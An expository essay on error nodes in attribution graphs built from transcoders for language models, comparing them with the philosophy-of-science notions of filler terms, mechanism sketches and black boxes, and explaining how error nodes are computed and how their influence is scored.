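# Error nodes and filler terms in mechanistic explanations of language models

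## Mechanistic explanation and replacement models

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Engineers specify how it learns but not what it learns, and the reasons for any one output are hard to find in the long list of numbers that results. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those reasons inside the network. One of their main methods is to approximate the model's computation with simpler parts that people can label, then draw a diagram of how those parts led to an output. The approximation is never exact, and the diagram includes the difference as "error nodes", which affect other parts of the diagram but have no causes within it. Philosophers of science use "filler term" for a word that stands where an account of how something works is missing. Comparing error nodes with filler terms requires knowing what a mechanistic explanation is and where the approximation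 error comes from.

### Phenomenon, parts, activities, organisation

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it. Philosophers have proposed many definitions of a mechanism since the 1990s. Stuart Glennan and others later settled on a minimal one, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015): a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. An influential earlier definition, by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, also required the changes a mechanism produces to be regular. The minimal definition drops this requirement, so a process that happens only once can have a mechanism, and so can one model's response to one piece of text.

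The greenhouse effect has all four elements. The phenomenon is that the Earth's atmosphere retains part of the sun's energy. The parts are the sun, the Earth and the gases of the atmosphere. The sun emits visible and ultraviolet light, which passes through the air. The Earth emits mainly infrared, which carbon dioxide, methane and the other greenhouse gases absorb. The organisation matters because the gases trap heat only by surrounding the Earth. The description also lets us predict the effect of changing a part. For example, more carbon dioxide in the air would trap more heat.

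The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a sandpile and a mantle clock to show that a mechanism depends on how its parts are organised. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged, whereas the clock works only if its parts are in the right places and act in the right order. The entry also distinguishes explanation from prediction. One can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but neither explains why the pole is that tall. Similarly, the ideal gas law does not explain why a gas expands as it warms, because it only describes that expansion.

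This distinction is unusually sharp for neural networks, because anyone who has a language model's weights can already describe it completely by writing it out as one function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, hold that such a description alone would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context. One can open a mechanical clock and watch it work, but with a network, they argue, one has to intervene by changing one internal quantity, holding the others fixed and seeing what changes. On the account of causation they adopt, one quantity is a direct cause of another if changing the first in this way changes the second.

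### The transformer and its neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two components, an attention sublayer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

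$$x_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer and $x_\ell$ is what the MLP reads. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more probable the model makes that token as the next one. Because the components only ever add, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the components so far, and one can ask of each term in the sum how much it contributed.

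The two sublayers do different work. Attention moves information between positions: it assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, copies over a transformed version of each in proportion to its weight, and adds the result. The pattern of weights depends on the text. The MLP works on each position separately and has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1x+b_1)$ are the layer's neurons.

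Neurons are easiest to use as parts of a mechanistic explanation when each responds to a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case as a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher manipulates it. A researcher could simply label that neuron. But neurons in language models often respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent relation, which researchers call polysemanticity. If a neuron is active on Korean text, legal citations and recipes, knowing that it was active explains little.

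The usual explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap and each neuron takes part in representing many of them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze the smallest case, two quantities that share a single dimension. No linear readout can recover more than half of the variance of each. If both quantities are usually zero, however, a readout with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, because they are seldom nonzero at the same time. Superposition therefore causes little error when concepts are sparse. Barez and colleagues warn that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons also appear when a network has enough dimensions for all its concepts, for example when the directions are orthogonal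 but not aligned with the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If neurons are the wrong units, one can train a second network to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $h$ from somewhere in the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, turns it into a much longer list $a$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}} \approx h.$$

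Each entry of $a$ is a feature, a learned unit that is active on few inputs. People can often interpret a feature, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It reads $x$, the input of an MLP layer, and has to produce that layer's output:

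$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

An autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, so it lists what is present at one point in the model. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for a step of the computation, which is what a mechanistic explanation has to describe.

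In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed a method for tracing circuits through MLPs with transcoders. An autoencoder feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a feature before an MLP to one after it means going through all of them, and the result holds only for that input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether the Polish feature always has this effect. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position is $a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $a_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_i$ is its decoder column and $e_j$ is the encoder row of the later feature. Only $a_i$ depends on the text,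 since $d_i \cdot e_j$ is fixed by the weights.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features on a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The sample is small and the researchers judged the features themselves, but the results give no sign that transcoders' extra usefulness comes with less readable features. A later paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", complicates the comparison with neurons. To the extent that the subtitle's claim holds, some neurons were already readable.

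### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that persists through the network shows up as a new feature in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in this way and got a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their remedy, worked out at the AI company Anthropic, is the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Writing $a^{\ell}$ for the features that read at layer $\ell$,

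$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at the layer, $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$, and JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that lets a value through only if it exceeds a learned threshold. The seven Copenhagen steps collapse into features at layer 1. In the researchers' comparison of the two designs, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

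The shorter paths require more computation. A model with $L$ such layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, so even the 17 MLP layers of Ameisen and colleagues' small research model require 153 decoders. The shorter paths can also be less faithful, since the original model may pass through the steps that the transcoder skips.

One can use the transcoder to build a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for the transcoder's reconstructions and its attention running as before. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones. With the largest transcoder for the small model, which had 10 million features, the two models matched on 50% of prompts. Barez and colleagues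 caution that this figure comes from one small model and short texts, and may not carry over to larger models or unfamiliar material.

A replacement model can match the original on only half the prompts even when each transcoder imitates its own layer fairly well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes reconstruction, which is how close a transcoder's output comes to the true MLP output, from replacement, which is how well the whole substitute model approximates the original, measured by its output probabilities and most likely token. Errors compound across layers because a transcoder in a later layer reads a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have already altered, so its inputs differ from those it was trained on.

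### Why a gap must arise

The transcoder falls short of the layer it imitates because its training rewards something besides imitation. Dunefsky and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat y\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the true and the reconstructed output. The second term is the sum of all feature activations, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

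Copying a ReLU MLP's own weights into the transcoder would make the first term zero, because their formulas have the same form. But the transcoder's "features" would then be the MLP's original neurons, just as hard to read as before and with just as many active at once. Minimizing the first term therefore conflicts with sparsity, which is the reason for using a transcoder.

The penalty leaves an error even when the dictionary contains every feature needed. Suppose a layer's output is $y$ times a unit vector, and the transcoder has a feature with the same direction. The best activation $z$ minimises $(y-z)^2+\lambda z$, which gives $z = y-\lambda/2$ when $y$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The reconstruction is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect.

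Ameisen and colleagues use a gentler penalty for the cross-layer transcoder:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is another hyperparameter. Because tanh levels off, the penalty's downward pull on a strongly active feature is weak, but never zero. Multiplying the activation by the norm of the decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate, which would not make the features any sparser.

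Besides the penalty, Ameisen and colleagues attribute error to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the model might represent. Barez and colleagues add that some of what an MLP computes may not be a sparse sum of directions. In the small model, larger transcoders had lower error at about the same sparsity. The best had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

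To study a single prompt, researchers add to each reconstructed MLP output the exact difference between it and the true output, and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states, because the differences were computed for that prompt.

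Researchers use the local replacement model to draw a diagram called an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". That continuation is the phenomenon to be explained. The parts are features, such as those active on the word "Digital" and those that promote a particular first letter. Their activity consists of raising or lowering one another and the output, and the edges of the graph show how they are organised. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for one of the words, the features for that word's first letter weakened, as expected from the graph.

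So far this fits the philosophers' definition well. But the graph also contains error nodes, which are the differences that the researchers put back. These nodes feed into features and into the output, sometimes heavily, and no one can say what they do or what caused them. This raises the question of what kind of explanation a graph gives when some of its nodes are unexplained.

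## Mechanism sketches, black boxes and filler terms

Philosophers of science had terms for incomplete explanations long before attribution graphs existed. Their current vocabulary derives from Carl Hempel's "explanation sketch", which can be understood only in relation to his idea of a complete explanation.

### Hempel's explanation sketch

For Hempel, to explain an event is, in the basic case, to deduce it. The premises are particular facts $C_1,\dots,C_k$ and general laws $L_1,\dots,L_r$, and the conclusion $E$ is a sentence that describes the event:

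$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\; L_1,\dots,L_r \;\vdash\; E.$$

Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) uses an example from the philosopher John Dewey. While washing dishes, Dewey took glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped and shrank back inside. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, which expanded and pushed out the soap film. When the glass cooled, so did the air, and the bubbles receded. The explanation relies on particular facts, including the temperatures and the puddle of soapy water on the plate, and on the laws of gases, heat exchange and the elasticity of soap film. Dewey only hints at some of these laws and leaves out others, but Hempel treats them as presupposed because a physicist could write them all down.

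In a 1942 essay, Hempel argued that a proper historical explanation needs a general law that covers the case, but that historians usually offer only explanation sketches. These indicate, more or less vaguely, the laws and initial conditions that the historian considers relevant. A sketch can guide the further empirical research needed to turn it into an explanation.

Later philosophers kept Hempel's idea that a sketch falls short of a standard and indicates what is missing, but they changed the standard. For Hempel, a sketch lacks laws and facts, and the explanation is complete once the event can be deduced from them. However, a successful deduction can leave out whatever produces the event. For example, one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but neither produces the height. Philosophers who study mechanisms look instead for missing parts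 and activities.

### Schemata, sketches and bottoming out

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) write a mechanism schematically as A → B → C. Each arrow stands for an activity, something a part does to bring about the next stage. If nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. A complete description runs from the initial to the final conditions without such gaps.

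This standard doesn't require a mechanism for every activity, all the way down to fundamental physics. Machamer and colleagues argue that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in components that a field accepts as relatively fundamental. Molecular biologists stop at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, which push, fit together, attract, bond and diffuse. They do not usually go on to the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond. The stopping point differs between fields and can move as a field changes. A biologist who writes that two bases form a hydrogen bond can therefore omit the physics of the bond without leaving a gap in the explanation.

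Machamer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incomplete description. A mechanism schema is an abstract description that can be filled in with known parts and activities. Their example is James Watson's 1965 diagram, in which DNA gives rise to RNA and RNA to protein. The words "transcription" and "translation" on its arrows each abbreviate a long series of steps that biologists know. A mechanism sketch is a description for which nobody can yet supply the bottom-level parts and activities, or whose stages have missing pieces, which they call black boxes. Researchers turn some sketches into schemata by filling the boxes, and abandon others when new findings go against them.

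A schema and a sketch can look the same on paper, so telling them apart requires knowing what researchers knew at the time. In 1953, an arrow from RNA to protein would have belonged to a sketch, because nobody knew what puts amino acids in the right order. By 1965 biologists knew this, so the same arrow belonged to a schema.

Later usage is looser. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, places schemata on a continuum between sketches and ideally complete descriptions, according to how much detail they omit. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, even allows a schema to contain black boxes. The 2000 definition is more useful for judging gaps because it distinguishes details an author chose to leave out from those nobody could have included.

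### What a filler term hides

A sketch can mark a gap with an empty box or a question mark in the diagram. Craver worries more about gaps hidden by words. His examples of these filler terms are "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". Each suggests that something happens at a certain point in the mechanism but doesn't specify what.

Filler terms mislead partly because verbs usually describe activities, so any verb on an arrow in a diagram can seem to describe one. Machamer and colleagues take up the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "cause" is a highly general word, which acquires a definite meaning only through more specific verbs such as "scrape", "push" or "burn". Many uses of "encode" have the same weakness, because the word fills the place of a verb like "push" without specifying what happens.

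Siegel and Craver give an extreme case in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. Asked why a sleeping pill helps people sleep, someone answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to bring on sleep. Asked how the hippocampus encodes memories, someone answers that it has the function of encoding memories. Both answers have the form of an explanation but only restate the question.

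Craver considers filler terms harmless when everyone treats them as placeholders for future work, or when people can replace them with a mechanism the field already accepts, as with "coding" in DNA. They become an obstacle when people forget that they are provisional. If "encode" means "some-process-we-know-not-what" and its users no longer notice, Craver argues, they have only the illusion of understanding. Diagrams make this easier, since a labelled box looks like a real component and an arrow can conceal a crucial step. He adds that anything can go into a box-and-arrow diagram, so the format does nothing to rule out bad explanations.

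Placeholders also have uses. Weiskopf compares filler terms to promissory notes that further analysis has to redeem. A good placeholder limits what could fill it. If we know what comes before and after the gap, a proposed component has to turn the first into the second.

Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, holds that sketches are partially explanatory even as they stand, and takes his account of sketches from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He defends the claim with JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), a model of how people recognise objects. JIM is a seven-layer neural network that breaks an object down into simple shapes, such as cones and bricks, and identifies the object from their arrangement. It keeps track of which attributes go together using "fast enabling links", which no brain can contain because they carry signals at infinite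 speed. Weiskopf concludes that JIM has components that match nothing in the modelled system, and that one should not read it as the description of a mechanism.

Povich replies that the links stand in for whatever does this job in the brain. In his view they carry no explanatory information, but they serve as a black box, and the rest of the model can still describe real components. They also raise a specific research question, whether neurons can fire in step without changing one another's level of activity. On this account, a sketch earns its partial credit from the parts that correspond to something real, and the placeholder adds none, even if the model cannot run without it.

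### Phenomenal models and how-possibly models

A sketch also differs from a description that contains no mechanism. Siegel and Craver call a description a "phenomenal model" if it gives a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them, but not the causal structure inside. Ptolemy's astronomy let people predict where a planet would appear, but nobody now thinks that his circles upon circles explain why planets move. Craver puts phenomenal models at the far end of the range of sketches, as complete black boxes.

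Whether a description is merely phenomenal depends on the question. Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps to explain why the balloon popped, which is a question about the causes that led up to an event, because it relates the temperature she changed to the resulting volume. The law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because that is a question about the inner workings of a gas.

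Craver's case for going beyond phenomenal models is practical, since a person who knows the mechanism can say what would happen in more circumstances, including unfamiliar ones. He illustrates this with the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees that could push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When Povinelli used a tube with a small trap in its floor, three of seven animals learned to push from the side farther from the peanut, so that it did not fall in. They kept using the far side after he turned the tube over, even though the trap was now on top and harmless. On Craver's reading, they had learned a regularity without knowing why it held.

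How-possibly models describe conjectured parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. How-actually models describe the components that actually produce the phenomenon, and how-plausibly models lie in between. Machamer and colleagues point out that even a false mechanism can make a phenomenon intelligible.

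### Two separate scales

Craver therefore assesses a model on two scales, one running from sketch to complete description and the other from how-possibly to how-actually. Povich gives the clearest reason to keep them separate. Improving a sketch requires filling in details, but testing can turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually model without changing any part of it.

For example, a brain-imaging study that Povich describes tested one component of JIM. Participants saw two line drawings in succession and judged whether they showed the same object. In some pairs, each drawing contained half of the lines of every part, and in others, each contained half of the parts. Brain regions generally respond less when they process the same thing twice, so a weaker second response indicates what a region treats as the same. An area of the visual system involved in object recognition responded less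 when the lines differed but the parts were the same, but not when the parts differed. This suggests that the area represents parts, but does not establish that they are the particular shapes JIM uses. The study strengthened the evidence for this component of the model but did not change the evidence for the fast enabling links.

The history of research on protein synthesis, which Machamer and colleagues recount, shows that a more complete account of a mechanism can be less accurate. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram showing the energy source for the process and its site in the cell. Both were correct, but the diagram had no step that ordered the amino acids. In 1954 Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that the bases of RNA form holes of different shapes, that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it, and that neighbouring amino acids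 then bond. This supplied the missing activity, but it was wrong. Ribosomal RNA turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for their different proteins. In the accepted account, messenger RNA carries a copy of the DNA sequence, and transfer RNAs deliver the amino acids and form hydrogen bonds with the matching bases of the messenger.

| | Important gaps remain | No important gaps |
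|---|---|---|
| **Conjecture (how-possibly)** | JIM's account of how the brain links the attributes of a shape | Watson's holes in RNA |
| **Well supported (how-actually)** | Zamecnik's diagram of 1953 | Messenger and transfer RNA |

It is unclear whether "how-actually" means true or well confirmed. Craver writes that how-actually models describe real components, which suggests truth. Weiskopf objects that any one of several conjectures might happen to be true, but it remains a conjecture until evidence singles it out. For him, the scale from how-possibly to how-actually measures support. The two readings classify a well-confirmed but false model differently, though nobody could identify such a case at the time.

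Weiskopf also objects that the scale from sketch to completeness mixes two kinds of shortfall, coarseness and error. Describing the hippocampus as three regions, rather than as an intricate arrangement of cell types and layers, is coarse but correct. A model that leaves out a working part, or includes one that does not exist, is wrong. Counting details doesn't distinguish between these shortfalls, so a low score for completeness might reflect harmless coarseness or a serious omission.

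### From black box to described component

A nerve cell sends a signal by letting sodium and then potassium ions through its membrane, which briefly changes the voltage across it. Craver illustrates phenomenal models with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations describe how readily the ions pass at each voltage and moment, but how the membrane let them through was a black box.

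In the 1960s the physiologists Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to use the word "channel" to explain how ions cross the cell membrane. Hille later recalled that they assumed ions pass through water-filled pores, that the pores are proteins, that sodium and potassium have different ones, and that gates open and close them. Many colleagues thought this premature. At meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, he wrote, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to say first that it had "absolutely no mechanistic implications". These scientists treated "channel" as an openly acknowledged filler term for whatever let the ions through, while Hille already used it as a how-possibly model, so listeners had to ask a speaker which was meant.

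Over the following decades, channels became components that researchers could describe. Biochemists isolated and sequenced the proteins. Physiologists recorded the current through single channels, altered the channels by mutation and blocked them with drugs. These independent methods agreed, which Craver takes as a mark of a real part. His other marks are that the part has a stable set of properties, can be used to change other things, and exists under the conditions in question.

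Machamer and colleagues describe how a sodium channel opens. A coiled section of the protein carries evenly spaced positive charges. A change in the voltage across the membrane repels these charges, which turns the coil and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped sections then move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium, which flows in. The description also accounts for a tiny movement of charge that accompanies the opening and has no apparent role in signalling. According to Craver, this movement equals the charge that the turning coil carries across the membrane. In 2006 there were still several competing models of the voltage-sensitive part, so some details remained open.

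### Three questions for a filler term

These stages suggest a test, which none of these philosophers states in quite this form. A term is a filler term if the answer to each of the following questions is yes:

1. Does it occupy a place in the mechanism?
2. Does whatever it stands for contribute to the phenomenon?
3. Is its working left undescribed?

A term occupies a place in a mechanism only if it stands for something between other parts or stages. "Channel" did so from the start, since ions began on one side of the membrane and ended up on the other. "Dormitive virtue" does not, because it names the pill's whole effect and has no position among the steps that lead to sleep.

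Experiments can test whether a component contributes to a mechanism. Craver describes two complementary approaches. One changes the component to see whether the behaviour of the whole changes, and the other activates the whole to see whether the component responds. Neither requires knowing how the component works. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin prevents the nerve signal by stopping sodium from passing through the membrane, which shows that the passage of sodium matters, whatever the structure of the pore. Craver lists the membrane around a nerve cell's nucleus among the parts that are irrelevant to the signal, so leaving it out of a diagram of the signal does not create a gap.

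Whether a term is a filler depends on what the field knows and on the level at which its descriptions stop. "Transcription" is not a filler term in Watson's 1965 diagram, because biologists could already describe its steps. "Hydrogen bond" is not one either, because molecular biologists' descriptions usually stop at that level. "Channel" was a filler term in 1965 but no longer is, because biologists have since learned how channels work.

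An empty box can also meet all three conditions, but readers can see that it is empty, whereas they may mistake a filler term for an explanation. The test therefore identifies a gap without determining whether the gap does harm, which depends on whether the people who use the term remember what it stands for.

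## How an error node is computed and scored

Researchers compute an error node by subtraction, so its contents and its weight in an explanation depend on how they do the subtraction and how they use the result. Ameisen and colleagues devised the standard procedure, which always starts from a single prompt.

### Adding the error back

Four steps turn a prompt and a trained transcoder into a local replacement model:

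1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store the input $x^\ell$ and the output $y^\ell$ of every MLP, the attention patterns, and the normalisation denominators. (A transformer divides the residual stream by these denominators before a sublayer reads it, and they depend on the stream itself.)
2. Pass the stored MLP inputs through the transcoder to get the feature activations and the reconstructions $\hat y^\ell$.
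3. At every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, subtract the reconstruction from the true output:

$$e^{\ell}_c = y^{\ell}_c - \hat y^{\ell}_c.$$

4. Build a second model in which each MLP's output is $\hat y^\ell_c + e^\ell_c$. Hold the errors, attention patterns and denominators at their stored values.

Each vector $e^\ell_c$ becomes one error node. The small research model has 17 MLP layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the correction in words as the MLP's output minus the reconstruction, but one of its formulas reverses the terms. Adding the reversed difference to the reconstruction would double the error instead of removing it.

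With the correct order, the new model's outputs match the original's exactly. Nothing before the first MLP has changed, so the features there have the same activations as in step 2 and give the same reconstruction. Adding the stored error restores the true MLP output. The next layer then receives the same residual stream as in the original run, and the same holds at every later layer up to the logits.

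Adding the errors back reproduces the model's logits exactly, regardless of the transcoder's quality. Suppose that a transcoder has no features. Its reconstruction is zero everywhere, so each error equals the entire MLP output, and adding the errors back still reproduces every logit. The graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs, and nobody could learn from it what any MLP did. A transcoder with ten million random features would also give an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the features describe the model's computation.

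The replacement model lacks these corrections, so it is informative that it matches the original model on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere can severely degrade the result.

Researchers can also test the local replacement model by changing something inside it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. If researchers alter a feature, the original MLPs compute new outputs, but the local replacement model keeps adding the old errors. One layer after such a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

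Some results of such experiments are also nearly guaranteed. If a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A while attention stays frozen will almost always weaken B, because the experiment and the edge rely on the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat knock-on effects as the real test. If A excites B and B excites C, the test is whether suppressing A also weakens C and the output.

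### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four types of node. Token nodes represent the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, feature nodes represent active features at particular positions, error nodes represent the vectors $e^\ell_c$, and output nodes represent the most probable next tokens. Edges start at token, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Researchers who work with open models often build these graphs with the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which handles models with up to 14 billion parameters.

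The weight of an edge is the amount that the source directly adds to the target. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$,

$$g_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A route can stay at one position in the residual stream, or it can move between positions through the frozen attention. An error node has no activation and no decoder vector, so its entire error vector takes their place:

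$$g_{e\to t} = e^{\top}J\,v_t.$$

The matrix $J$ maps a vector from the layer and position of the error to those of the target. If the target is a feature, $v_t$ is its encoder vector. If the target is an output token, the open implementation sets $v_t$ to the vector that converts the residual stream into that token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. An edge into an output therefore measures how much the source raises that token's logit relative to the average logit.

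Freezing the attention patterns and the denominators makes these weights exact. The only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the threshold each feature applies to its input, and that input is the sum of the feature's incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s g_{s\to t}.$$

The edges include whatever attention moved between positions, but not why the model attended to those positions.

The effect of an error node depends on the direction of its vector as well as its length. Suppose a target feature has the encoder vector $(1, 0)$ and $J$ leaves the error vector unchanged. An error of $(0.4, -2)$ adds 0.4 to the feature's input. An error of $(0.9, 0)$ is less than half as long but adds 0.9. The reconstruction errors of 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku measure only the distance between the reconstructions and the true outputs, so they do not determine how strongly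 error nodes affect a graph. If these percentages are based on squared length, as the training loss is, a typical error vector is about a third as long as the true output in the small model and nearly half as long in Haiku.

### Why error nodes have no incoming edges

An edge can end only at a node whose value the local replacement model computes from earlier nodes. Features and outputs can have incoming edges because each is a weighted sum of earlier nodes, except that a feature also applies a threshold. An error node is a stored constant that no change to an earlier node can alter, so it has no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Token nodes have no incoming edges either, but they are the prompt, where an explanation of the output should start, while an error node acts as an input in the middle of the network.

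Error nodes in a transcoder graph have no incoming edges because of how the method builds the graph. In the original model, the error at a layer depends on the residual stream there, and therefore on everything earlier layers wrote to it. Researchers could use gradients to estimate how much each earlier node affected the error. Samuel Marks and colleagues used gradients to build an earlier type of graph from autoencoder features, called a sparse feature circuit, in which error nodes can have incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues describe such gradient-based estimates as fast but of lower quality than the exact weights of a transcoder graph. Researchers would also learn less from an incoming edge to an error node than from one to a feature. The edge would identify an earlier feature that affected the error, but the error vector would still have no label.

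### Influence on the output

An error node can affect the output directly or through a chain of features. To combine all these routes, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for its target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|g_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|g_{s'\to t}|}.$$

Each row of $A$ now gives the shares of one node's input and adds up to 1. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. Paths of two steps appear in $A^2$, paths of three steps in $A^3$, and so on, so the total influence of every node on every other is

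$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the network, which limits the length of every path. The output's row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the output. If the graph has several output tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

In an invented example, a graph has one token, two features (F1 and F2), two error nodes ($e_1$ and $e_2$) and one output. F1 gets all its input from the token. F2 gets 0.6 of its input from F1 and 0.4 from $e_1$. The output gets 0.7 of its input from F2 and 0.3 from $e_2$.

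| Node | Share of its input from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.3 | 1 (by convention) |
| F2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Token | no inputs | 0.42 |
| $e_1$ | no inputs | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| $e_2$ | no inputs | 0.3 |

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each influence. If one error node adds 5 to a feature's input and another subtracts 5, they cancel, yet both count as large influences. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, but that would ignore every inhibitory effect.

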